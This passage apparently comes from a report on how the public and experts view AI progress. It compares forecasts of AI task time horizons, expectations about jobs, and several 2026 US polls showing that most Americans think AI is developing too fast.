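The public is more worried than the experts but expects slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the two groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026, with the public expecting an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and the experts 3.4, but they disagreed about what would follow. Both dates in the last row of the table may already be wrong, because Naam's extension of METR's results puts the best models well past eight hours by September 2026.

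LEAP's panelists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

People who expect slower progress are also more likely to expect job losses. These views are compatible because AI does not have to reach human level to reduce employment, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had shown with industrial robots. The experts may have thought that AI would become very capable and that people would find other work, as Autor had argued. Pew's experts worked on AI, so they knew more about it than most people, but they also had more to gain from it and were not experts on employment. Their optimism about jobs therefore deserves less weight than their knowledge of what AI can do.

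The two surveys produced almost the same result for experts on AI's overall effect, 56% and 57.5%, but very different results for the public. LEAP's survey came two years later and may have offered different answer choices. Its public participants had also agreed to make detailed forecasts about AI, so they were probably more interested in it than most people. Other Americans may know too little about AI to have any date in mind for eight-hour software tasks.

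In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Calls to slow down

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was too fast.

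The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly may not have changed much during the year. In February Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63%, and in May YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found 71%. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%, so the gap between the two polls could come entirely from the answer options they offered.

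CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. Later that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The machine rebellion of *R.U.R.* had become a common fear, but 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

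About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers, with similar support in both parties. In Gallup's survey, only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. If workers answered the AP-NORC question much as other adults did, at least half want this protection without having that worry.
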